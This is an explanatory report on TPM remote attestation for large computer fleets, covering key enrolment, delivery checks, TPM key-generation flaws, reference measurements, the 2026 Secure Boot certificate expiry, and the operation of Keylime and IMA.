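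These protections matter less to an agency that enrols its own laptops, because it wants to know which laptop is responding. NSA suggests using a hash of the EK as an asset tag. The agency still has to run credential activation, because the design that protects an individual from a website also leaves it without a ready-made signing key.

Computer makers can do this work instead. Keylime's *IDevID and IAK*, documentation from an open-source attestation project, describes identity keys that the TPM generates in the computer maker's factory. The maker's CA certifies the keys after checking that they are in the right TPM. A machine with such keys could prove its identity the first time it starts. NSA considers these keys necessary for automatic enrolment, in which a new computer joins the network with no administrator present. The buyer then has to trust the computer maker's provisioning as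 well as the TPM maker's, and every machine carries a permanent signing key that identifies it.

### Checking a computer on delivery

A *platform certificate* links a TPM to a particular computer. The computer's maker signs the certificate during manufacture. It identifies the computer by manufacturer, model and serial number and lists the internal components. It may also identify the TPM's EK certificate, in which case a buyer can trace the TPM that answered the challenge to the machine that the maker shipped. Otherwise, the buyer can only match the serial number, which is on the case and in the firmware.

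NSA's *Procurement and Acceptance Testing Guide for Servers, Laptops, and Desktop Computers* (2023) advises buyers to run an automated test on every computer at the receiving department. The test checks that Secure Boot is on, that the TPM is enabled and activated, and that a valid platform certificate matches the computer's components. NSA recommends that the purchase contract treat any machine that fails as defective and require its return, so that the department can enforce the test against suppliers.

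If an agency orders a laptop with 16 GB of memory and the reseller fits 32 GB before delivery, the maker's certificate still lists 16 GB, so the legitimate upgrade looks the same as tampering. NSA advises buyers to require the reseller to issue a *delta platform certificate*, a signed amendment that records the change. Delta certificates can also build an audit trail of repairs and firmware updates over the machine's life. Checking a machine against its certificates then depends on the resellers' record-keeping, and one missing delta certificate can lead an agency to return a sound machine.

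A match with the certificate is good evidence against careless substitution but weaker evidence against skilled forgery, because software on the computer usually reads a part's model and serial number from the part itself, and a counterfeit could return copied values. The Security Protocols and Data Models (SPDM) standard, which NSA lists as a future technology, would let a disk or network card authenticate itself with a key.

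NSA recommends starting with pilot programmes and testing a random sample of machines until the process is fully automatic, preferably on an isolated network. In 2023 it wrote that most makers offered platform certificates, sometimes as an optional item. In 2024 it wrote more cautiously that some vendors generate them for specific business and server models, and that a buyer may need a special product code or a particular sales representative to get one. Both statements can be true, since a maker can offer the certificate and still ship most of its machines without it.

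NIST's more practical companion guide, SP 1800-34 (2022), describes how its staff and a group of vendors built and tested such a system. NSA's guide lists what buyers should demand and refers them to NIST for how an acceptance test works. In NIST's project, Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Intel each brought their own verification tool, while HP Inc. brought two laptops and its own management software. An agency that buys from several makers may therefore have to run several tools, or use a common one that accepts all their certificates.

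The common tool in the project was HIRS, the NSA prototype discussed earlier. It includes an Attestation Certificate Authority, which enrols machines. An administrator can set it to check a machine's EK and platform certificates before it issues a certificate for the AK. This ties the AK to a particular computer, because credential activation shows that the AK is in a given TPM and the platform certificate shows that the TPM belongs to a given computer. With this setting, a machine that fails its delivery check cannot enrol, so it never gets a key that other systems accept.

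### Keeping the records right for years

An agency with computers from several makers must choose how its CA will recognise a trustworthy EK. Microsoft's *Key Attestation*, a specification for Windows certificate servers, gives two methods. The server can check the EK's hash against a list that an administrator maintains, or it can check that the EK's certificate chain leads to the TPM maker.

Certificates need less record-keeping than a list of keys. A fleet of 20,000 laptops might need only a few makers' root certificates instead of 20,000 list entries. But someone has to obtain each root from a trustworthy source, add new ones as makers change their CAs, and remove any that a maker withdraws. A root also admits every TPM the maker has certified, including one in a laptop that an attacker bought in a shop. The list admits only machines the agency has registered, but the agency has to register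 each machine at a time when it trusts that machine. The two methods work well together if the agency checks certificates at delivery and then adds the accepted EKs to the list.

Some machines have no EK certificate. Chiang, in a tutorial on TPM keys, writes that makers sign EK certificates only "in some cases" and that platform certificates are rarer still. Without a certificate, the agency can read the EK on delivery and trust it from then on, which detects later substitution but not a false TPM that was already there on delivery. If a certificate exists, it may be in the TPM's memory or on a website. Staff on an isolated network, such as one that carries secret material, cannot download it from a website when a machine arrives, so they have to collect it in advance.

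Ordinary maintenance also changes the records:

| Event | Effect on the keys | What administrators have to do |
|---|---|---|
| New motherboard with its own TPM | New EK, and no AK | Enrol the machine again, remove the old keys, obtain a delta certificate |
| TPM cleared | EK normally survives, but the owner's keys do not | Create a new AK and repeat credential activation |
| AK compromised | EK unaffected if the fault is limited to the AK | Revoke the AK certificate and enrol a new AK |
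| Computer sold or scrapped | EK still works | Remove the EK from the list, revoke AK certificates, clear the TPM |

Clearing a TPM is not enough to retire a machine, because the EK survives. Microsoft's Device Provisioning Service enrols devices from a list of EKs and does not check who owns the TPM, so it still recognises a cleared device when it next connects. Whoever buys an old laptop could therefore enrol it under the agency's own records.

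A TPM's EK can change. *Device Identity Attestation with tpm2-tools* (Struk, 2020) quotes the developer William Roberts as saying that a TPM derives the same EK from the same parameters more than 99 percent of the time. The exception is an optional command that replaces the secret seed from which the TPM derives the key. A verifier cannot easily distinguish a machine with a new seed from one with a replacement TPM, and the maker's certificate for the old EK does not cover the new one.

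### When the chips make weak keys

A routine repair affects one machine, but a flaw in how a chip generates keys can affect thousands. In 2017, researchers disclosed such a flaw, known as ROCA, in chips from the German company Infineon. An RSA key depends on two secret prime numbers, whose product is public. From 2004 to 2017, Infineon used a method that chose primes of a special form, which made it practical to work out the primes, and so the private key, from the public key without touching the chip.

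Suppose a chip picks only two-digit primes that end in 1. That leaves 5 of the 21 two-digit primes (11, 31, 41, 61 and 71), and the product of any two also ends in 1, as in 31 × 41 = 1,271. An attacker has fewer primes to try, and the last digit of the public product hints at which keys to attack. Infineon's pattern was much more complicated, but it also reduced the possible primes and left a fingerprint in the public key.

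How easily an agency could recover depended on where its EKs came from. In *TPMScan*, Svenda, Dufka and colleagues (2024) studied data from 78 TPM firmware versions by six makers, gathered over seven years from university machines, a testing cluster and volunteers' computers. In the ROCA-affected Infineon versions, the 10,400 RSA keys generated on the chips carried the fingerprint, but the two EKs the researchers had from those versions did not. They concluded that Infineon had generated the EKs elsewhere and loaded them into the chips. This can shorten production, because a discrete TPM takes seconds on average, and occasionally minutes, to generate an RSA key, and a whole batch has to wait for the slowest chip.

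Loading a key from outside creates another place where someone could steal it, but here it seems to have helped. If the EKs were sound, an agency could update the TPM firmware, create new AKs and storage keys, and enrol them against the existing EK certificates. Two EKs are a small sample, so an agency would have had to check its own EKs, which it could do using their public keys.

Suppose 6,000 of an agency's 20,000 laptops had affected TPMs, and each needed a technician for 15 minutes to suspend disk encryption, update the TPM and enrol it again. That would take 1,500 hours, or nearly four weeks for ten technicians working 40 hours a week. If the EKs were weak too, the agency might have to replace the motherboards. At 90 minutes each, this would take 9,000 hours, or more than five months for the same team, and the agency would also have to pay for parts. If the agency kept its machines'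 public keys in a database, it could at least find the affected laptops without visiting them.

Infineon got a corrected version certified within six months of the private warning. Svenda and colleagues found that customers generally have difficulty following corrections and other changes to TPMs. Intel's firmware TPMs changed how they choose RSA primes three times between 2015 and 2022, and Infineon's did so twice. The researchers could not find explanations for such changes in the public certification documents they inspected. There were 85 of these documents for version 2.0 TPMs, but Intel's and AMD's firmware TPMs had no certificate under either of the two main schemes.

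One of the new flaws they found directly affects attestation. Many signature algorithms need a fresh secret number for each signature, separate from the nonce that the verifier sends. Three Intel firmware versions always used the same value for the last 32 bits of that number. The researchers recovered the private key from nine signatures without observing the chip as it signed. An earlier timing attack on the same products needed about 1,300 observed signatures. If an affected AK used one of the two vulnerable algorithms, an attacker with nine stored quotes could forge more. A firmware update does not protect a key that the TPM had already used, so the owner also has to replace the AK.

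Certification did not catch every fault. A certified version from the Taiwanese maker Nuvoton always set the first bit of that secret number to 1 in one algorithm. The bias is too small for known attacks to exploit in practice, but the researchers argue that testing should have found it. Two Nuvoton versions also produced signatures for direct anonymous attestation that matched no published revision of the standard, so a service that checked them according to the standard would reject a genuine TPM. Because volunteers supplied much of the data, the study does not show how many computers run the faulty firmware versions.

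A verifier that learns of a flaw in a version of TPM firmware needs to know which machines still run it. The firmware itself reports its version number in a quote, so compromised firmware could report a false one. The Trusted Computing Group's *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version* (2025) addresses this with a small bootloader inside the TPM that measures and verifies the main firmware before starting it. Keys can then depend on the firmware version, so an old version cannot use a key meant for its replacement.

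### Replacing RSA before quantum computers arrive

A large quantum computer would undermine enrolment as well as quotes. An attacker could use it to compute the private half of an EK from the public half, which is in a certificate that anyone can read. The attacker could then open the package in credential activation and enrol an AK made in software. The attacker could also forge certificates from any CA that signed with RSA or elliptic-curve keys.

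Version 185 of the TPM specification, from March 2026, adds the signature algorithm ML-DSA for AKs and, according to the Trusted Computing Group, ML-KEM for EKs, an algorithm for establishing shared secrets. In August 2026 the group defined what sellers may claim about post-quantum cryptography (PQC). Under Trusted Computing Group's *Is your TPM truly PQC ready?* (2026), a "PQC-ready" TPM meets version 1.07 of the group's profile for PCs. A "PQC-upgradable" TPM does not yet meet it, but its owner can update it securely in the field, by a process that is itself safe from quantum attack. The group warns that a ready TPM does not make the whole computer ready. Its certification programme for these TPMs was still in preparation, but Help Net Security's *New TCG guidance gives buyers a way to test PQC-ready TPM claims* (2026) reports that buyers can meanwhile ask vendors for evidence against the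 written requirements.

Products were at an early stage in 2026. Infineon (2026) said that its current TPM protects its firmware updates against quantum attack, and that its next generation would add ML-KEM and ML-DSA. In July, SEALSQ's *Physical AI Requires Quantum-Safe Chips Today* (2026) said the company was sending customers samples of a TPM with the new algorithms. SEALSQ expected the protection profile, which laboratories will use to evaluate such chips, to be ready in December for approval by the French cybersecurity agency, after delays that affected the whole industry. It urged most commercial customers not to wait for certification, but SEALSQ sells these chips, and its advice is less useful to a government office that is allowed to buy only certified equipment.

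Ishikiriyama (2026), in *wolfTPM Now Supports the Infineon SLB9678 with Post-Quantum Cryptography*, describes a demonstration in which an Infineon TPM signed with a form of ML-DSA on the chip. However, the demonstration ran ML-KEM on the host processor, so it did not show a quantum-resistant EK being used in enrolment. The TPM was connected to a small controller board, and its supporting software had not yet appeared in a regular release.

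An update might add the new algorithms to the TPM in a computer already in service, but the maker's certificate would still cover the old EK. An agency could in principle use credential activation again, with the old EK, to confirm that a new quantum-resistant key is in the same TPM, and then issue its own certificate for the new key. It would have to do this while the old EK was still secure, because afterwards the exchange would prove nothing. For computers that stay in service for ten years or more, the agency may have to start before it has any evidence that an attacker has a quantum computer able to break the old EK.

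## Deciding which measurements count as good

Once an agency has certified a laptop's AK, it can trace a quote to that laptop's TPM. Suppose a quote arrives with a valid signature and a log that replays correctly, and the log shows that the firmware hashed a bootloader and got a value beginning 9c41. That value could belong to last month's official release or to a program that an intruder installed yesterday. Nothing in the quote distinguishes the two, so the verifier needs a reference value from somebody it trusts.

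Secure Boot needs only a short list of accepted signers, but an attestation verifier needs a separate value for every release it accepts.

### How 12 components make 72 combinations

The security blog Unmitigated Risk's *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server*, whose writer has worked on firmware transparency at Google, gives an example of a small fleet. The computers are all the same model, but they run a mixture of 3 firmware versions, 2 bootloaders, 4 kernels and 3 initial disk images. An initial disk image is a small set of files that a Linux kernel uses before it can read the main disk. If any version of one component can occur with any version of the others, the number of legitimate states is

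$$3 \times 2 \times 4 \times 3 = 72$$

With five hardware models, the number is 360. If the measurements also cover the options that administrators pass to the kernel at start-up, the number has no practical limit.

The number of approved values a verifier needs depends on what it compares. Suppose an agency approves five laptop models with three firmware versions each, and two bootloaders, four kernels and three disk images that are the same for every model. A quote contains one digest for all the selected registers, so a verifier that compares only that digest needs a value for each of the 360 combinations. Approving a fifth kernel adds 90. If the laptop also sends its individual register values, the verifier can compare each register separately. For one model, it then needs 3 values for the firmware, 2 for the bootloader and, if the kernel and disk image share a register, 12 for those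 two, or 17 in total. If the verifier compares individual log entries, it needs 3 + 2 + 4 + 3 = 12 for one model and 24 for all five, and a fifth kernel adds one.

Drivers and attached devices do not always start in the same order, even on one machine with unchanged software, which adds to the number of legitimate register values. Two components that can start in either order produce two possible final values, and five that can start in any order produce 120. According to Unmitigated Risk, the Trusted Computing Group's specification states that, for operating system start-up code, "there may never be a single 'known good' PCR value". Start order matters less when the verifier checks log entries, because it judges each one separately.

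Regenscheid and Scarfone (2011) reported in *BIOS Integrity Measurement Guidelines*, a NIST draft, that firmware measurements differed in practice between computers of the same make and model, which made it hard to tell an altered BIOS (the older name for a PC's main firmware) from a genuine one. One possible cause is that a machine measures its serial number or clock settings together with its other configuration data. Regenscheid and Scarfone proposed separate registers for code, configuration, and private data such as serial numbers and password hashes, so that two identically configured machines would match in the code and configuration registers.

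Some measurements are also hard to interpret. For a block of firmware, the log often gives only a memory address and a size. Unmitigated Risk reports that Dell extends proprietary configuration data into PCR 6 in undocumented formats, and that Intel shares the methods behind some of its measurements only under non-disclosure agreements. An agency can still record these values on a clean machine and notice when they change, but it cannot calculate them in advance or work out what changed.

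### Four ways to judge a quote

Unmitigated Risk describes four approaches, which it ranks from the strongest assurance and highest operating cost to the weakest and lowest.

| Approach | What it detects | What it misses | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match of PCR values with a fixed list | Any change in the selected registers, including harmless ones | Flaws in approved software | New values for every update |
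| Rules applied to the event log | Unapproved components, outdated versions, Secure Boot switched off | Anything the rules omit or the verifier cannot interpret | Log-reading software, knowledge of each vendor's formats, revised rules |
| Signed baseline, which accepts any PCR values that a trusted key has signed | Values that nobody approved | The signer's mistakes, and old baselines that nobody withdrew | New signatures before each update, protection of the signing key |
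| Identity only, by checking the EK | A machine that the agency never enrolled | Every change to the software | Enrolment records |

Exact matching suits enclaves, isolated environments inside a processor, because one program image always produces the same measurement there. Laptops and servers change too often for exact matching. Unmitigated Risk notes that even Keylime recommends matching PCR values only where the boot chain seldom changes.

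The attestation services of Intel, Google and Microsoft's Azure cloud check properties of the event log instead. A new firmware version then changes one entry, and a rule such as "Secure Boot must be on" stays the same. However, each log entry contains a hash and a description, and the machine extends only the hash into the register. Software that already controls the machine can therefore relabel an unknown driver as an approved one, and the log will still replay correctly. The verifier can prevent this attack by judging the hash instead of trusting the description, or by hashing the data in the entry and checking that the result matches the logged hash.

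With a signed baseline, the agency's security team installs an update on test machines, collects the resulting PCR values and signs them. The verifier needs only the team's public key. The same method can keep sealed disk keys usable after an update, because a TPM can release a secret for any PCR values that a chosen key has signed. If the team signs the new values before the update goes out, each laptop can still read its disk. Signatures on old values also remain valid, so the team needs a way to withdraw approval from firmware that is later found to be flawed.

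Unmitigated Risk ranks signed baselines below log rules, but the ranking depends on how carefully each is used. A team that signs only values it has reproduced can be nearly as strict as exact matching, and a careless log policy may let unknown drivers through. A baseline's greater disadvantage is that it covers whole registers, so the number of version combinations matters again. An agency can limit that number by updating all its laptops together. If each of the four components exists only in its current and previous versions, one model has 16 legitimate combinations instead of 72.

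Checking identity alone can find unregistered laptops and replaced motherboards, but a registered laptop with a malicious bootloader would pass. An agency can combine approaches, for example by requiring exact matches from a few sensitive servers and applying log rules to the rest.

For the three approaches that examine software, most organisations get their values from a *golden image*, a reference installation whose measurements they record and approve. This method depends on someone knowing that the reference machine is clean. If it arrived with altered firmware, the agency would approve the alteration for all its computers. The company that built the firmware could publish the correct hash.

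### Fifteen years of asking vendors to publish

Regenscheid and Scarfone wrote in their 2011 draft, SP 800-155, that computer makers "SHALL" provide reference measurements for firmware code, broken down into the smallest units they update separately. The makers would vouch for these values with certificates. Administrators would record the configuration settings when they set up each machine, since a maker cannot know which settings a customer will choose. The draft reserved "SHALL" for requirements that were feasible in the near term with available technology, so NIST did not regard publishing these measurements as a research problem.

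NIST never finished its draft guidelines, SP 800-155. Even a final version would have been voluntary for private companies, and the requirements were addressed to vendors, over whom NIST has no authority. Dick Wilkins of the firmware company Phoenix Technologies said in a talk, *Firmware Integrity Measurements and Attestation*, that the guidelines had not been widely accepted or implemented, and that NIST had begun working with the Trusted Computing Group on specifications the industry might accept. The group circulated *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Integrity Measurement Specification* (2020), a review draft of requirements for PCs that comply with SP 800-155. NIST retired SP 800-155 in October 2024.

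The Trusted Computing Group also defined the *Reference Integrity Manifest* (RIM), a list of known-good measurements that the supplier signs. TianoCore explains that NIST's draft gave general requirements without implementation details, while the RIM specification defines the structure a verifier uses to compare expected values with actual ones. According to NSA, a computer may need RIMs from several suppliers, such as its manufacturer and the operating system vendor, and each supplier must issue new values when its component changes.

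NSA distinguishes RIMs from software bills of materials, which list the components of installed software. The hashes in a bill of materials may not match what the TPM records, so an agency that requests only these lists in its contracts may have no reference values for checking start-up measurements.

Network equipment is an easier case. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024), published as RFC 9683, describes how to attest routers, switches and firewalls. The verifier must receive signed reference values from whoever it accepts as the authority on the software, often the manufacturer. Such equipment typically does not sleep, and the procedure leaves out the privacy protections that a person's laptop might need. The RFC also excludes devices that the end user assembles from several vendors' hardware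 and software, and an ordinary Linux server is closer to that excluded case than to a router. The three writers worked for the NSA and two large makers of network equipment, Juniper and Cisco, but the IETF published the RFC for information only, not as an Internet standard.

*Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) defines CoRIM, the IETF's more general format, for many kinds of device. Each supplier can provide values for the part it knows best, and a verifier combines them. A reference value can also describe an undesired state, such as a release with a known flaw. For some components, CoRIM can set a minimum security version instead of an exact value, so a rule that accepts version 7 or later also accepts version 8 without an amendment. This works only if the device reports a version number that the verifier has reason to trust. A TPM's measurement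 of a bootloader is just a hash, so a minimum-version rule would not shorten the list of accepted measurements for most existing PCs.

CoRIM was still a draft on 1 November 2026, in the working group's final round of comments. In *Scaling Remote Attestation*, Jeremy O'Donoghue of the industry body GlobalPlatform reports on a workshop where participants expected older attestation formats to remain in use alongside the new standards for some time. They concluded that wider use depends as much on coordination among suppliers as on technology.

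### Who publishes in 2026

In November 2024, NSA found that few vendors published measurements and wanted them to calculate and publish reference integrity manifests (RIMs) automatically with every product revision. According to an April 2026 post on Unmitigated Risk, most manufacturers still did not publish reference values, and no public database of good TPM measurements existed. The post argues that signed measurements from companies such as Dell, HP, Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel would make the greatest difference, but it names no PC or server maker that already publishes them for every release.

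This is one practitioner's account, without a count of vendors. It is credible because the writer has built such databases, and because large cloud services would have less reason to work around missing values if vendors supplied them. Some vendors may still provide values to particular customers under contract.

Weak demand is a likely cause of the shortage, since few customers attest and no rule obliges vendors to publish. The lack of a finished CoRIM standard does not explain it, because vendors could have used the RIM model that the Trusted Computing Group published in 2020.

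Google keeps a public log of the factory images for its Pixel phones. Anyone can check whether an image is in the log, so Google could not easily give one customer a secretly altered version. Unmitigated Risk proposes a similar log for firmware measurements. A verifier that accepts a vendor's signed values has to trust the vendor, but a public log would let outsiders notice if the vendor signed different values for different customers.

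### How the 2011 certificates ran out

When disk encryption depends on accepted values that have fallen behind a machine's software, the user cannot get in without a recovery key. An administrator can reduce the risk of a lockout by sealing the disk key to PCR 7, which records the Secure Boot policy, instead of PCR 0, because an ordinary firmware update normally doesn't change that policy. In effect, the owner trusts the signers of the start-up software instead of particular versions of it, though the signers' certificates also need replacing eventually.

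In 2011 Microsoft issued the four certificates that most Windows PCs use for Secure Boot. The first expired on 24 June 2026 (Notebookcheck, *Microsoft Secure Boot AMA June 2026 highlights fleet risks*, 2026), and all four had expired by late October (Maldonado, *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente*, 2026). Many PCs built since 2024 and almost all those shipped in 2025 already contained Microsoft's replacements, dated 2023 (Microsoft, *Refreshing the root of trust*, 2026). The others needed an update, which Microsoft's Nuno Costa called one of the largest coordinated security maintenance efforts in the Windows ecosystem (quoted in Help Net Security, *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices*, 2026).

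Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) explains that computers with only the old certificates still start normally and receive ordinary Windows updates after expiry, but cannot receive new protections for the early part of start-up, including lists of revoked software. Expiry does not change the certificates in the firmware, so it does not change PCR 7. On a Microsoft forum page from Pearl-Angeles (2026), an administrator asked whether expiry would stop such a PC from starting or trigger a BitLocker recovery key prompt. Another user answered no to both, which is consistent with Microsoft's account.

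Installing the new certificates changes the Secure Boot policy, which caused trouble for some fleets. In May, Windows Latest's *Microsoft conducted an AMA about Secure Boot* (2026) reported that some HP business laptops were stuck asking for recovery keys and could not install the new certificates. One administrator also revoked the 2011 certificate, after which computers could no longer start from the organisation's network server.

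*Windows 11 Secure Boot certificates have expired* (Windows Latest, 2026) includes figures that one administrator gave in July. He managed about 3,700 Dell and Lenovo computers with a team of three. About 500 had failed to apply the update settings from Intune, Microsoft's device management service, and the error report gave no useful explanation. Of the about 2,800 computers the team had processed, about 30 had needed a BitLocker recovery key. The team had stored its keys in three places, so the recoveries took time but apparently caused no data loss.

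That is a recovery rate of about 1.1 percent. At the same rate, an agency with 20,000 laptops would have to help about 210 users, which is manageable if it has their keys. The figure comes from one fleet, and administrators with problems are more likely to post on a help forum, so the typical rate may be lower. Microsoft said that the update should not trigger recovery and blamed customised PCR settings or faulty firmware when it did. Neither cause is rare enough to ignore, since choosing the PCRs is a normal part of configuring disk encryption.

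If this fleet had also attested against a list of exact PCR 7 values, about 2,800 healthy computers would have failed the check, because every successful installation of the new certificates changes the register. By comparison, 30 computers needed recovery keys. Windows installs the certificates itself and can prepare its own disk key for the change, but someone has to give an outside verifier the new values. The verifier would also need to accept several legitimate states during the changeover, because some machines have only the old certificates, some have both sets, and some have had the old ones revoked. With log rules, the agency could add the new certificates to its accepted list once and later remove the old ones.

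Attestation could also have helped with the update. The security company Eclypsium wrote that most enterprises could not tell which of their devices still had the 2011 version of an important Secure Boot key. Eclypsium sells firmware security products, so it has an interest in stressing this gap. But the event log does record the Secure Boot keys and certificates behind PCR 7, so an agency that collected its machines' logs could have searched them for the old key, even if it had never used a quote to refuse a machine.

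Microsoft also had difficulty with the variety of firmware. It grouped devices by firmware version and rated its confidence in the update for each group, based on reports from Windows computers that had already installed the update. When one administrator updated the firmware of a Gigabyte motherboard, its rating fell from high confidence to no data, although its certificates had not changed. Microsoft had reports from a great many computers, but it had to collect new evidence for each firmware version. A government network that sends no such reports contributes no evidence about its own unusual machines, so its staff have to test each model themselves.

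Some machines may never get the new certificates. Some need a firmware update first, which the manufacturer may offer only during the support period. Windows versions that no longer receive updates are excluded unless the owner has enrolled in Microsoft's extended support programme. A machine without the new certificates can keep producing the same PCR 7 value for years, and a verifier with that value on its list will keep approving the machine even though it misses every new revocation. The agency has to decide when to remove the value from the list, and whether it can afford to replace the machines that then fail attestation.

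## Running attestation across a fleet

Once an agency has enrolled its machines and chosen reference values, it can check any one laptop. To check a whole fleet, it has to repeat the exchange thousands of times a day and decide in advance what to do with a machine that fails.

### The operating cycle

| Step | What happens | What the operator chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A check starts on a schedule or after an event | The interval, and events such as start-up or a request for sensitive data |
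| Challenge | The verifier sends a nonce and a list of PCRs | Which registers to ask for |
| Evidence | The machine returns a quote and its logs | Whether the logs cover only start-up or also later programs |
| Appraisal | The verifier replays the logs and judges the entries | Exact values, log rules or signed baselines |
| Verdict | The verifier records a pass or a failure | How many failures count, and how to treat silence |
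| Action | The relying party or an administrator responds | Alert, quarantine, denial of access or revocation of keys |

*rApp/xApp Attestation* (2026), a proposal for attesting the applications that control mobile phone networks, would put the attestation frequency, triggers, failure threshold and response into the operator's policy. The operator's existing management software could then apply these settings automatically.

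The interval between quotes determines how long an intruder can work before anyone notices and how much load the verifier must handle. If 100,000 machines each send a quote every ten minutes, the verifier must process 14.4 million quotes a day, or about 167 a second. With one quote a day from each machine, it processes little more than one a second, but an intruder may go unnoticed for up to 24 hours.

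In *Evolution of Remote Attestation*, a 2026 review of 110 papers, Wegscheider, Hilbig and Schreck point out that malware can escape occasional checks by changing the machine's state between them. This matters most when a check covers only the current contents of memory. If a machine measures a malicious program into its TPM registers at noon, a quote taken at six still reflects it unless the machine has restarted, which the quote's counters would reveal.

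A missing quote is harder to interpret. The laptop may be switched off in somebody's bag, or an intruder may have stopped the software that answers challenges. If the verifier treats every missing quote as a failure, each holiday produces thousands of alarms in a large fleet. A practical alternative is to grant network access only to devices that have passed attestation recently, so that the verifier doesn't need to check an absent laptop until its owner wants to reconnect.

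Keeping a server away from other machines until it passes attestation is also safer than cutting it off later. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (Mosayyebzadeh, Mohan and colleagues, 2019) describes a system for customers who rent whole physical servers, including government bodies that do not want to trust the cloud provider with their data. Each new server first enters an "airlock", an isolated network where the customer's own verifier checks its firmware. Only a server that passes joins the customer's other machines. The check made setting up a server take about 25 percent longer, for a total of about three minutes. The system also kept checking servers in use, detecting a violation in under a second and cutting the server off in about three seconds.

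In *Trusting the Cloud-Native Edge*, Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues (2024) took a similar approach with machines outside a data centre, where a stranger might reach them. They connected attestation to Kubernetes, widely used software that distributes programs over a group of computers. Attestation added about 10 seconds to a machine's start-up. When the researchers started the machine with an unknown kernel, the verifier reported the failure within 7 seconds, and the system withdrew the machine's permissions and sent it no credentials. The test used a single laptop, so it shows that the steps can run automatically but gives little evidence of how they would perform across a large fleet.

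An agency may also need to prove, years later, that a machine passed attestation on a given day. Red Hat's *Keylime's durable attestation makes security auditable* (2023) proposes keeping the attestation policy, and the link between each EK and AK, as dated entries in a tamper-resistant log. If investigators later find that an intruder controlled the server that enrolled the machines, they can use the log to work out which past results depended on a false enrolment.

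### Measuring programs after start-up

Boot measurements usually end with the operating system's kernel, but a server may then run for months. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) continues the record. Before a program runs, the kernel hashes its file, adds the hash and the file's path to a list in memory, and extends a PCR, normally number 10. A remote verifier can replay this list against a quote as it does the boot log.

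Two policies determine the attestation result. The *measurement policy*, on the machine, sets which files the kernel hashes. It can cover programs alone or also the other files they read. The *runtime policy*, on the verifier, lists the hashes the operator accepts and the paths the verifier should ignore. Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 includes a signed measurement policy for remote attestation, according to Red Hat's *Enabling remote attestation with IMA measurement*.

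Unlike the boot log, the IMA list keeps growing while the verifier reads it. If a program starts after the TPM signs the quote but before the machine sends the list, the list contains an entry that the quote doesn't cover. The verifier therefore replays the entries only until it reaches the signed value. In the toy version of the extend rule given earlier, entries of 5, 8 and 2 take the register from 0 to 25, 58 and 16. If the TPM signed while the register held 58, the verifier accepts the first two entries as complete and leaves the third for the next check. It can also store the 58 and start from there next time instead of replaying thousands of old entries.

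IMA hashes a file as the kernel loads it, so it records nothing if an attacker exploits a flaw in a running program and changes only its memory. Containers are packages of software that run side by side on one kernel, and standard IMA cannot tell one container's entries from another's (Ferro, Bravi and colleagues, *Privacy-Preserving Container Attestation*, 2025). A verifier for one customer would therefore see what other customers ran on the same server, and an unapproved file in one container could make the whole server fail attestation.

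### Keylime and HIRS

Keylime is the best-known open-source system that runs the whole attestation cycle. It originated at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that works for the US Defense Department. Schear, Cable and colleagues, who introduced it, blamed the low use of trusted computing on its complexity, poor performance and incompatibility with virtual machines.

Keylime has four parts:

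- The *agent* runs on the machine under examination and collects quotes and logs.
- The *registrar* enrols the machine and checks that its AK belongs with its EK.
- The *verifier* sends challenges, judges the answers and issues a notice when a machine fails.
- The *tenant* is the command-line tool through which an administrator manages the machines.

The verifier repeats its challenge for as long as the machine is in service. Keylime accepts a TPM only if a manufacturer on its list has certified it, according to *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023). Keylime can also send secrets to a machine. The tenant sends the agent an encrypted package and half of the key, and the verifier sends the other half only after the machine passes. Keylime's *Attestation Security* suggests a similar arrangement, in which a key server unlocks an encrypted data store only after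 the system holding it has passed.

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts open-source cloud computing projects, accepted Keylime in September 2020 at its entry level, "Sandbox". CNCF's project page, *Keylime*, lists 888 contributors from 287 organisations. These numbers reflect interest among developers but don't measure how many machines Keylime checks.

HIRS, NSA's own prototype, does a narrower job. It enrolls machines, appraises their evidence and reports what has changed. According to NSA, it can alert an owner to changes in hardware, firmware below the operating system and privileged software. This suits an office that wants an analyst to review unexpected changes. Some commercial products that watch computers for signs of intrusion also monitor boot measurements, and a few assess whether a machine is trustworthy.

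### The 2025 case study of Keylime

In *Towards Continuous Integrity Attestation and Its Challenges in Practice* (2025), Ruffin, Wang and colleagues tested how Keylime and IMA work together. According to *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026), they found that healthy machines failed attestation and that an attacker could tamper with a machine without making it fail.

The false alarms came from unexpected updates to the operating system. As with firmware updates, a healthy machine fails attestation if it installs new files before the operator has added their hashes to the runtime policy. Ozga, Le Quoc and Fetzer had described the same problem four years earlier in *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (2021), and concluded that so many false positives make monitoring unreliable.

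Keylime's security advice makes frequent updates harder to handle. Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring* recommends creating the runtime policy on a computer that is permanently isolated from the internet, because anyone who can alter the policy can get a malicious file approved. An operator who follows this advice has to carry every update to the isolated computer, and a Linux distribution may release updates several times a week.

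Ruffin and colleagues also identified five vulnerabilities that let an attacker escape detection by IMA. IMA's design, and common ways of configuring it, make several assumptions that can fail like this:

| Assumption | Why it can fail | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Some locations are safe to ignore | An unapproved program in an ignored directory raises no alarm, and IMA policies often skip file systems held in memory | Few exclusions, and separate controls on who can write there |
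| A file needs measuring only once | If a file first runs in an ignored location and then moves within the same file system, IMA adds no second entry | Restarting the machine, which starts a new list |
| A replaced program is gone | An old version that ran before a security update can run again without a new entry | Restarting after security updates |
| Measuring the interpreter is enough | For some scripts, IMA records only the program that reads the script | Changes to the kernel and to each interpreter |

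Linux now lets an interpreter check with the kernel whether a script should run, and IMA can measure the script when it does. This won't cover all scripts until every interpreter adopts the check. In early 2025, kernel developers still lacked a good solution for old versions of programs.

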